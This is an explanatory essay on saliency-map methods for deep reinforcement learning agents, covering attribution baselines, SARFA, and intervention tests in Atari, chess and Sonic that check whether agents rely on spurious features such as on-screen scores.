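A saliency method that produces the same map for a trained and an untrained network may still be working correctly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives an example in which noise scattered across pictures of handwritten digits revealed the correct answer through its intensity. A gradient-based method produced identical-looking maps for an untrained network and for one with over 99% accuracy. The example is contrived, but it shows that a network can learn to use the same pixels that an untrained network happens to respond to.

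### Why a black baseline hides black pixels

Some gradient methods also depend on a reference colour. Integrated gradients compares the real image x with a baseline image x′, which stands for missing information and is often completely black. The method fades the baseline gradually into the real image and averages the derivative for each pixel along the way. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

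IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

The scores for all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the two images. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it scores zero however strongly the network responds to it. In the one-pixel model above, the derivative is always 1, so integrated gradients with a black baseline gives exactly the scores in the black-patch column.

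*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a killer whale. The network identifies the animal correctly, but the map leaves out its black parts. The article's second example is a hypothetical medical model that treats very low blood sugar as dangerous. With a baseline of zero, the method would give no importance to a blood sugar reading of zero, although that level would be fatal.

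In colour images, the same problem affects each channel separately. Suppose an agent has to tell a red object, (255, 0, 0), from a white one, (255, 255, 255). Both have the same red value, so the agent must use green or blue. But those channels are already zero on the red object, so they get a score of zero with a black baseline. The object's entire score comes from the red channel, which can't be used to tell the two apart.

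The article compares several alternatives:

- **The most distant image.** Each baseline pixel is as far as possible from the real one. No pixel matches its baseline, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the original image.
- **A blurred image.** This gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- **Random noise.** Some baseline pixels match the real ones by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem.
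- **Other images from the training data.** Averaging over these avoids a single blind colour but takes more computation.

For a game-playing agent, the last option could mean using frames from other moments in play. A black enemy would then get credit if other frames showed something lighter in the same place. But a wall that looks the same in every frame would always match its baseline and score zero, even if the agent used it to steer.

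The article does not conclude which baseline is best, partly because the tests also have to replace pixels with something. On 1,000 images, the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test blurred the highest-ranked pixels. Huber and colleagues found the same kind of match with black and grey patches.

### Choosing a fill for an agent

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), a study of image classifiers, explains part of this dependence. It proves that even a linear model has no single best saliency method. In a linear model, each pixel adds its brightness times a fixed weight to the output. Setting a pixel to zero removes that product, so the deletion test favours methods that take brightness into account, including occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the output by the noise times the weight, whatever the pixel's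 brightness, so the test then favours the plain derivative.

In experiments on a large image classifier, the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was steadier across 11 fills because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. A method could therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal again, without finding the features that the network uses on ordinary images.

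This weakness may also affect the Atari benchmark, whose insertion tests start from a completely black or random frame. Neither is neutral, since some agents gave these frames strongly negative values and some valued them more highly than the real frame. Huber and colleagues tried forcing every curve to run from 0 to 1, but the scores then varied far more. They think this happened because the formula inverts the curve whenever the agent values the black or random frame above the real one.

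Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information while keeping the image close to the network's training data. None of the existing fills they tested did both well. They propose generating an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer. This fill balances the two goals better for image classifiers, but they did not test it on game-playing agents.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared different fills in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* while developing VisionMask, which trains a second network to draw a saliency map for each action without changing the agent. During training, the method keeps the pixels that the map marks and replaces the rest with a fill. The agent should still choose the same action. When it receives only the unmarked pixels, it should have no preference between actions.

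The fill therefore affects both what the second network learns to mark and how the map scores in a test. Zuo and colleagues considered black, another constant colour, blurring and cropping, and report that the environment's background colour worked best. Their experiments covered six environments, including Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Enduro and the 3D shooter VizDoom.

This fits the one-pixel example, where only the background colour gave empty space a score of zero. But a background-coloured fill, like object masking, works less well in a game such as Enduro, where no single colour matches the whole background.

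Huber and colleagues recommend choosing the fill to suit the question. Ms. Pac-Man has a black background, so a black patch roughly shows how the output would change if an object were absent. A grey patch shows how the agent responds to a grey square in the maze, which researchers rarely want to know. A black patch on a light background has the same problem, because it adds a dark object instead of removing one.

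A researcher can also compare maps made with several fills. If an enemy ranks high under only one fill, that map alone is weak evidence that the agent relies on the enemy.

These comparisons cannot confirm that a map is correct, because nobody knows the full mechanism inside a trained agent. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) proposes testing explanation methods on the console itself, whose workings are completely known. The researchers rebuilt the Atari 2600 in software so that a program can calculate derivatives through it, and their versions match the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. The derivatives are approximations because the real machine works in discrete steps.

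The console has separate settings for the colours of the players, the playfield and the background, so a researcher could check whether a method traces a pixel's colour to the setting that produced it. Maier and colleagues have demonstrated the idea only on the path from the joystick to the screen, and they have not compared black, grey and blurred fills.

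## Separating what matters to one move from what matters to every move

Even with a well-chosen fill, a saliency map depends on which changes in the agent's output count towards the score. Covering an object may lower the value of every action equally, which does not explain why the agent moved left rather than right. It may also raise the value of an action the agent did not take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which is designed to filter out both effects.

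The main example comes from chess, where a researcher can perturb the position by taking a piece off the board. The chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 (written Bb6). This traps Black's queen and a rook, and it works because a white knight protects the bishop there. Without the knight, Bb6 loses most of its value compared with other moves, so a good saliency map should mark the knight.

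The white queen is not part of the trap. Removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so the values of all moves fall by about the same amount. Object masking uses only the value of the chosen move, so it highlights the queen. A map of the state value also highlights it.

A black pawn on c6 causes a different problem. Without this pawn, Bb6 looks relatively worse only because another bishop move, Bb4, gets better, as Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a web summary. The blur method adds up changes across all actions, so it marks the pawn too.

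### Specificity and relevance

SARFA compares the Q-values in the original state s with those in the perturbed state s′. It first converts the Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1, using a function called the softmax. The share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

**Specificity** is the drop in this share after the perturbation:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

**Relevance** measures how little the perturbation disturbs the other actions relative to one another. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the rest (P_rem) before and after, and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This number is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

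D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × ln [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is therefore 1 if the other actions keep their shares and approaches 0 as the disturbance grows. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An early version of the Atari benchmark by Huber and colleagues gives K as the divergence D itself. That would reverse K's meaning, because a region that left the other actions undisturbed would get K = 0 and a score of zero. The journal version gives K as 1 / (1 + D), though with the two sets of shares in the opposite order. Both versions report the same SARFA results, so the calculation probably did not change.

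Suppose an agent assigns Q-values of 3, 2 and 0 to the actions left, right and fire, so it chooses left. The table compares four possible perturbations. The "all-action" score is half the sum of the squared changes in the Q-values. The blur method uses the same formula with logits.

| Effect of the perturbation | New Q-values (left, right, fire) | Object masking | All-action | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
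| Only left gets worse | 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Left gets worse; right and fire swap values | 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All three get worse equally | 2, 1, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only fire gets better | 3, 2, 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The action "left" loses the same share in the first two cases, but SARFA scores the second lower because it also disturbs "right" and "fire". The all-action formula instead scores the second nine times as high as the first. SARFA also gives exactly zero when every move gets worse equally, as when White loses the queen.

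The relevance term K helps much less with the pawn's case. When only fire gets better, the score is 0.36, almost as high as when only left gets worse. With K = 1 the score would be 0.44, so K reduces it by less than a fifth. K has little influence when Δp is smaller than K, and K falls below one half only when D exceeds 1, which can happen if a move that looked hopeless becomes the best alternative. In this example, plain object masking handles the pawn's case better because the value of the chosen action does not change.

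The relevance term can also lower the score of an object that matters. In Pong, the ball's position affects whether moving up is better than moving down, but also whether moving down is better than staying still. Covering the ball could therefore change the order of the actions that the agent rejected, which would lower the ball's SARFA score.

Another weakness is that the softmax depends on the scale of the Q-values. In Seaquest, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average. If these were the only two actions, the softmax would give them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a perturbation that removed the gap would give a Δp of 0.01. Multiplying every reward by 100 would leave the agent's choices unchanged but raise the gap to 4 and Δp to 0.48.

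### Tests with chess players

Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts, all rated above 2200 on the Elo scale of playing strength, marked the pieces that were important for that move, and the researchers kept the pieces chosen by a majority. They then tested how well each saliency method separated these pieces from the others. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which means a marked piece would outrank an unmarked one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

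SARFA did better than object masking and the blur method's formula. The harmonic mean of specificity and relevance also did better than either measure alone and than three other ways of combining them. Removing a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant left the result at 0.92, as did removing one that SARFA had scored as unimportant.

Huber and colleagues object that this test measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's. The objection is especially serious for spurious features, because if an agent chose its moves for a bad reason, an accurate map would not match the experts' judgments and would get a low score. Stockfish also differs from the agents in Atari studies, since it searches ahead and rates positions with heuristics. Puri and colleagues show maps for a trained agent, LeelaZero, but only as examples.

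In a second study, 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur method's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object masking | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

If the answers were split evenly, each condition had 150, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the 16-point gain from SARFA, although answers from the same player are not independent. The other two maps were worse than no map. The paper's text doesn't fully match these figures. It describes object masking as marginally better than no map, and the gains reported in its introduction, nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time, do not follow from the table.

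The study shows that SARFA maps make good hints. Marking the pieces involved in the correct move narrows a player's search for it, even if the player learns nothing about how the program chose it. In another position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and the SARFA map marks the queen, a rook and a bishop. Puri and colleagues explain that the rook will give checkmate while the bishop guards the king's escape square. Their explanation is sound, but it comes from their knowledge of chess, since the map contains only a score for each piece.

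The maps change with the move. When Puri and colleagues made saliency maps for the three best moves in one chess position, a pawn on g7 stood out only in the map for the queen move that protected it. A map of the position's overall value could not show this difference between moves.

The Atari evidence is weaker. Puri and colleagues applied SARFA to the A3C agents and sample frames from the hint-pixel study, in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, using the same blur. The SARFA maps highlight fewer regions, and the researchers describe the extra regions on the older maps as irrelevant to the action. They did not test this by changing the game or measuring the agent's response, and a map with fewer bright regions is not necessarily more accurate.

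### The score display in Ms. Pac-Man

Huber and colleagues compared the methods on Atari agents more systematically. None of the SARFA maps they inspected for Ms. Pac-Man marked the in-game score, while maps from all the other methods frequently did. An earlier version of the paper makes the same observation without limiting it to Ms. Pac-Man.

The score is a good indicator of the state value, as Huber and colleagues note, but under the rules a player doesn't need it to choose the next move. Suppose that hiding the digits lowers the agent's estimate of the state value by d and leaves the advantages alone. Every Q-value then falls by d:

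Q(s′, a) = V(s) − d + A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − d

Object masking and Occlusion Sensitivity give the digits a score of d. The all-action formula gives ½ × n × d² for a game with n actions. In the softmax, subtracting d multiplies every term by exp(−d). This factor cancels out, so Δp is zero, which makes the SARFA score zero too.

Contrast alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the maps, because SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity both used small black patches in the main tests and so erased the digits in much the same way. Wang and colleagues' derivative maps of Enduro fit the same explanation, since the score appeared on the state-value map. But this evidence comes from only a few frames, and Huber and colleagues did not count how often each method marked the score.

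They did measure the broader difference between state value and advantage, using the insertion metric, in which a good map makes the agent's output recover quickly. The Q-value represented the state value. Their estimate of the advantage cancels any change that affects every action equally, because it subtracts the average Q-value. These are the average results when both the maps and the test used black:

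| Game | Q-value, Occlusion Sensitivity | Q-value, SARFA | Advantage, Occlusion Sensitivity | Advantage, SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

In all four games, Occlusion Sensitivity did better on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage. The pattern is less consistent when the test uses random noise. With grey squares for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurred circles for SARFA, SARFA was clearly ahead on the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly ahead in Frostbite, but behind in the other two games.

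Saulières rightly describes SARFA as one of the two best methods on this metric, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants to know why an agent rates its position as good or bad. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) draws the same distinction in chess. Its method divides a program's evaluation of a position into additive contributions from the pieces, whereas SARFA explains why the program chose a move.

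A highlighted score display on an Occlusion Sensitivity map may show only that the agent uses the digits to estimate future reward. On a SARFA map, the same highlight would suggest that the digits favour one action over others, which is much harder to justify under the rules of Ms. Pac-Man. Changing the digits in the game, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar, would check this directly.

A feature that affects only the state value can still harm training. Wang and colleagues point out that algorithms such as DQN, which learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, need accurate state values in every state. If the digits distort those estimates, they could influence what the agent learns to do later, even though they don't affect its choice in the current frame.

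### Spurious features that pass both tests

SARFA measures whether a region affects the chosen action, and a spurious feature can do that as well as a legitimate one. If an agent reads its next move from a hint pixel, and covering the pixel lowers the value of that move but leaves the others unchanged, Δp is high and K is 1. The ball could produce the same scores, as in the first row of the three-action example. SARFA would be right to mark the pixel, but recognising that the agent shouldn't use it requires knowing the rules of the game.

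SARFA can also miss a spurious feature. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that it perturbs each feature separately and ignores how features depend on one another. Suppose an agent can recognise an enemy by either its colour or its shape. Removing only one changes nothing because the agent can still use the other. Both features would therefore score zero, although the agent would no longer recognise the enemy if both were removed.

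SARFA also cannot show that an empty space matters, because it only removes things. A gap in a wall may be the whole reason for a move, but it contains nothing to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest adding objects to empty places as a future extension. They also warn that removing objects can create states the game does not allow, such as a chess position without a king or a game of Pong without a paddle. They excluded the kings from their chess maps, but blurred Atari frames have the same problem.

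## The Breakout tunnel and the Amidar score: testing a map by changing the game

Perturbation methods edit the image without changing the state of the game. Atrey and colleagues instead moved bricks and enemies and changed the score inside the game, then had the game render the new frames. If people had been interpreting saliency maps correctly, these changes should have altered the maps and the agent's play in predictable ways.

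### What researchers had claimed from maps

In Atrey and colleagues' survey, only 3 of the 46 claims based on saliency maps had further experimental support. None of the 30 claims based on Jacobian maps or attention layers had such support.

Two of the three experiments come from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. When they added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched more games and found that it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies.

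Zahavy and colleagues (2016) argued from Jacobian maps that DQN relies on the score display in Breakout. The second screen differs from the first only in the score, so an agent that relies on those digits might play the second screen badly. They suggested training an agent that cannot see the score. Atrey and colleagues also list this claim as untested in their survey.

They also suggest why people make such claims so readily. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into types of objects and working out what causes what. A person who sees a bright patch on a ball therefore tends to assume that the agent has a concept of a ball, and that several bright patches together reveal a plan.

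### Editing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent at play with a causal diagram, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect. In simplified form:

game state → pixels → network → logits → action → next game state

The first arrow is the game's drawing rule, F, which turns the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks into an image. Blurring alters the pixels after F has drawn them, and can produce a frame that F never would, such as one with a smudge for a ball. Changing the game state happens before the image is drawn, so F itself stays the same and still produces every pixel.

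The diagram leads to three kinds of intervention. They differ in what changes besides the pixels:

| Intervention | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes too | Moving the player to a new position |

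Most saliency methods use distortions. Whether an intervention preserves the semantics depends on the claim being tested. Having the game redraw the bricks in another colour preserves the semantics for a claim about tunnels, but not for a claim about colour. The scheme has no separate name for changing the concept on purpose, such as moving an enemy closer to see whether distance matters.

To make a claim testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

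{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

A researcher can measure the saliency of X and observe B, but has to infer R. Spelling out all three parts shows which observations would count against the claim.

Changing the state of an original Atari game is difficult because its source code is not public. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote games so that a researcher can pause play, export the state, edit it and resume. By May 2019 the suite contained Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with each of three algorithms to compare the new games with the originals. Scores and rankings were broadly similar, but Space Invaders scores were not comparable because the new version had only the first level.

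Atrey and colleagues trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar using A2C, a close relative of A3C, with a standard convolutional network and default settings. For each test, they made object-masking, blur and Jacobian saliency maps of the same altered states. They call their choice of model arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. The results may therefore not hold for other algorithms or games.

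### A tunnel on the other side of the wall

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Clearing a column opens a tunnel to the space above the wall, where the ball can bounce and remove many bricks quickly. Several papers in the survey claimed that agents learn to open tunnels on purpose, partly because saliency maps highlight the tunnel.

In the fixed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. Atrey and colleagues took a frame with a bright tunnel and changed it in several ways:

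- They mirrored the bricks from left to right and left the ball and paddle in place.
- They mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.
- They slid the bricks sideways by different distances.
- They slid the bricks and also moved the ball and paddle to the far left.

The bright patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so it did not simply follow the tunnel. Neither mirrored frame produced a mirrored map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the tunnel's saliency depends heavily on its location. They show only example maps and report no average for the tunnel region, so the size of the effect is unclear.

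Mirroring the whole scene is the most informative change. If only the bricks move, the tunnel's position relative to the ball also changes, and an agent that aims at tunnels might have good reason to respond differently. Mirroring everything keeps the relative positions and changes only which side of the screen the tunnel is on. The earlier frames in the network's input must be mirrored too, or the ball will seem to have jumped.

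These tests assume that an agent that has learned a concept will show similar saliency wherever the object is. Atrey and colleagues argue that training has already fixed what the network represents, so a change that preserves the concept should also preserve the saliency. But a network of this kind can treat the two sides of the screen differently, because the layer after its convolutional filters has separate weights for each location. An agent that nearly always made its tunnels on one side could learn to aim only there.

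A map of the original frame could then be accurate even though the general claim was false. The paper's wording allows for this, since it rejects the hypothesis only "for all possible tunnels".

Foley and colleagues had already tested the behaviour without saliency maps. They trained two agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), another policy-learning algorithm, for 10 million and 50 million steps. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of complete. They then measured the agent's median time to hit the last brick over 30 trials.

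The medians ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent with less training preferred the right side of the screen, and the one with more training preferred the centre column. Both kept sending the ball to their usual places whatever the bricks looked like. The agent with more training averaged 777 out of a possible 864 points, so an agent can nearly clear the game without being able to aim at a tunnel the researcher chose.

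These agents differ from the ones Atrey and colleagues mapped, but the results agree. *Free-Lunch Saliency* had similarly speculated that one of its agents had no concept of a tunnel and simply hit the ball wherever it had already broken through.

### Four ways to falsify the score

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies, and can press a button to jump past them. In the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues made, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character throughout the game.

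They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move. The second is possible because Amidar is deterministic. The same moves always lead to the same situation, so the score indicates how far along a familiar route the agent has come. They tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score as a guide around the board and therefore follows similar paths from game to game.

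Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples over the first 1,000 time steps of a game. They tracked the reward and the average saliency of a 25 × 15 pixel box around the digits.

All four changes reduced the reward, by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early. The saliency of the digits, however, followed nearly the same pattern as in unaltered games. The agent's play depended on the digits, although under the rules they have no effect on which moves earn points. In that sense the displayed score is a spurious feature, and the maps correctly marked it, but they did not show how much altering the score would reduce the reward.

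To measure this, the researchers calculated how far the reward and the saliency each departed from their values in the unaltered game, then correlated the two differences. The coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance if there were none.

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking, r | Object masking, p | Blur, r | Blur, p |
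|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | < 0.001 | −0.10 | 0.002 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | < 0.001 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Frozen at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Set to 3,000, then reduced by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | < 0.001 | −0.09 | 0.007 |

The paper's main text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in the appendix figures, given here, three of the four are significant. The relationship is weak either way, since even the largest coefficient, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

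The small p-values may also overstate the evidence. They match what 1,000 independent measurements would give, but consecutive moments of a game are too similar to be independent. After an agent died, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so early deaths affect both quantities and could produce some correlation by themselves.

A saliency map can be correct and still mark the digits as equally important for two scores that lead to opposite actions. Suppose an agent chooses between up and down, and blurring the digits always gives logits of (1, 1). When the display reads 150, the logits are (2, 1) and the agent goes up. When it reads 0, they are (1, 2) and the agent goes down. The blur method's formula gives the digits a saliency of ½ × 1² = 0.5 in both cases. The map measures the effect of removing the digits, so it doesn't show how the agent would respond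 to a wrong score.

The Amidar result therefore shows the limits of what a map can predict, rather than an error in the maps. It also doesn't establish how the agent used the score. If the agent looked up its moves from the digits, freezing them should have been at least as harmful as scrambling them. Yet when Atrey and colleagues describe the loss of performance, they single out the two changes that made the digits jump around. The agent may have played worse because it had never seen the digits change that way.

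This is a general weakness of editing game state. The edited images are ones the game can draw, but they can show situations that normal play would never produce, such as a score of zero beside a half-finished board.

### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues watched saliency maps of Amidar and thought that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in order to avoid them.

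They first recorded each of the five enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of normal play. Then they moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away and measured their saliency again. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency. A negative number means that nearer enemies tended to be more salient, as the hypothesis predicts.

| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
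|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial correlation. This is roughly right for object masking in normal play, except for enemy 4. The coefficient of −0.298 for enemy 2 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because its p-value of 0.35 fits a coefficient of about −0.03.

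The conclusion is too strong for the blur maps. Nearer enemies were somewhat brighter in all five cases, with p-values far below 0.001. A person watching those maps would have noticed a real but weak pattern, which explains at most about 10% of the variation.

The pattern mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that it was caused not by distance but by something else in the game that varied with distance. Only enemy 1 kept a weak effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.01), and ten such tests would produce at least one result like that by chance about one time in ten. The evidence against an effect is also limited, because the p-values for the other four enemies imply little more than a hundred measurements each, too few to detect a weak correlation reliably.

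The Jacobian maps add no evidence here. For every enemy, the appendix lists a slope, p-value and correlation of exactly zero after the enemy is moved. A correlation of zero cannot have a p-value of zero, so the calculation probably failed or the data had no variation.

Tosch and colleagues suggest why distance might matter so little to an Amidar agent. In normal play the enemies appear to follow fixed loops, so an agent can stay safe by learning when and where they will be. To test this, they made the enemies move differently, such as by turning at random or chasing the player on sight. With the jump button disabled, the agent they examined did about as well as usual against the normal loops but died quickly against every other kind of movement.

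An agent that has memorised the enemies' routes has less need to track how close they are. Its saliency maps could then be accurate, and the mistake would be assuming that it avoids enemies as a person would.

### Replies and later uses

Later work has mostly accepted the warning. Saulières refers readers to Atrey and colleagues' paper for a detailed analysis of how researchers use saliency maps with reinforcement learning agents. Maier and colleagues summarise it as showing that explanations based on these maps are often unfalsifiable and do not hold up. The survey gives good support for the claim that they are often unfalsifiable, but the claim that they do not hold up depends on three hypotheses, which Atrey and colleagues chose by watching maps for striking behaviour rather than by sampling from the 46 published claims.

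Recent studies keep the interventions but measure the agent's score instead of its saliency. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that saliency maps help find the regions that decide an action but cannot explain the reasoning behind it. They released HackAtari, which offers more than 224 variations on over 33 games, made by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory. One variation moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, a change much like shifting the bricks in Breakout.

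A lower score might only mean that the new version is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where the player has to cross a road. They also had people practise 15 games and then play one variation of each. People did better on 13 of the variations and worse on 2. IMPALA, which handled the changes best of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

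This comparison makes it hard to attribute the result to difficulty, but we can't tell from the score alone what the agent had relied on. Researchers can still use a saliency map to choose what to change next, which is the exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) returned to Toybox's approach and rewrote more than 45 games, so that researchers can also change the rules, the pictures of objects or the position of a ladder. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, and most modifications lowered the agents' scores. In several games, new pictures for the objects were enough to make an agent fail, even with the gameplay unchanged. By default these agents receive greyscale frames, so they see a change of colour only as a change of brightness.

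Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. They recommend reporting visual changes separately from changes to the rules or rewards. The distinction between semantics-preserving and fat-hand interventions addresses the same problem.

The closest parallel to the Amidar score is in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026). They studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that rewards each of 22 achievements once per game. The agent has no memory, yet its estimate of future reward falls as it earns achievements. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it judges its progress from its inventory, the tools and materials it carries.

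A Crafter experiment swapped the inventories between early and late moments of play and kept everything else the same. In 89.1% of the pairs, the state value was lower with the late inventory at both moments, compared with the 25% expected if each comparison were a coin toss. An Amidar agent could use the score in the same way, as a sign of how much of the game has passed. However, the inventory is not a spurious feature, because the agent needs certain tools to earn certain rewards in Crafter. The experiment also measured values, not saliency, and the agent received a symbolic description of the scene instead of pixels.

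In another test, Naderi and colleagues compared all four combinations of diamond or no diamond with iron pickaxe or no iron pickaxe, because an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The agent's value estimate was highest for the state with both in 95.6% of cases, so it did not simply rise whenever a diamond was in view. The same design would suit Amidar, where a researcher could combine a low or high displayed score with an early or late board and see whether the agent's moves depend on the score or the board.

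## The timer in Sonic and the obstacles in CoinRun

An agent that plays the same board every time, as in Amidar, can keep using the displayed score as a guide, but this stops working on a level it has never seen. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in *Sonic the Hedgehog* by hiding the scoreboard while training new agents, then measuring the agents' reward on unfamiliar levels. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, left the screen unchanged and instead edited the network of an agent that played CoinRun so that it responded less to certain obstacles.

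### How a clock can show an agent where it is

In Sonic, the character runs and jumps across a side-scrolling landscape. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) turned the game into a test of generalisation. An agent's total reward is proportional to how far right it moves from its starting point, plus a bonus for finishing the level. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others.

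Like Amidar, Sonic is deterministic. If an agent always reaches a pit 12 seconds into a training level, it can learn to jump when the timer shows 12 instead of responding to the pit. In a new level, the agent would still jump at 12 seconds, even though there may be no pit there.

The background can work the same way. As the character moves right, the clouds slide left, so a cloud's position indicates how far the character has come. Song and colleagues give this as one explanation for why their saliency maps highlighted clouds and textures.

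Learning to estimate the state value also encourages an agent to learn such cues. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an accurate estimate needs more information about the particular level than the best policy does. If one network produces both the value and the policy, these level-specific features can make the policy worse on new levels.

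### Covering the scoreboard

Song and colleagues' blur-based maps highlighted the timer in the top-left corner as well as the background objects. Blurring changes sharp details such as digits the most, so the highlight on the timer could have been an artefact of the method, but the researchers also ran two training experiments.

In one experiment, the agent saw only the scoreboard. It still reached the training target of 5,000 reward, so the scoreboard contains enough information to do well on the training levels. An agent that sees the whole screen might use other information.

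In the other, a black rectangle covered the scoreboard throughout training. The researchers tried this with NatureCNN, a small convolutional network like DQN's, and with the deeper IMPALA network. These are the average rewards on the unseen levels:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 10.6% |

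The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations. Both networks did better with less information, which is good evidence that the scoreboard had led them to learn something that didn't generalize.

The effect is small, though. Even with the scoreboard covered, the agents earned far less than the 5,000 they reached in training. Most of the failure to generalise therefore probably had other causes, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because the test runs began from various positions in the levels. The clouds and textures may be among these causes, but Song and colleagues did not remove them from Sonic, so that part of the saliency map remains untested.

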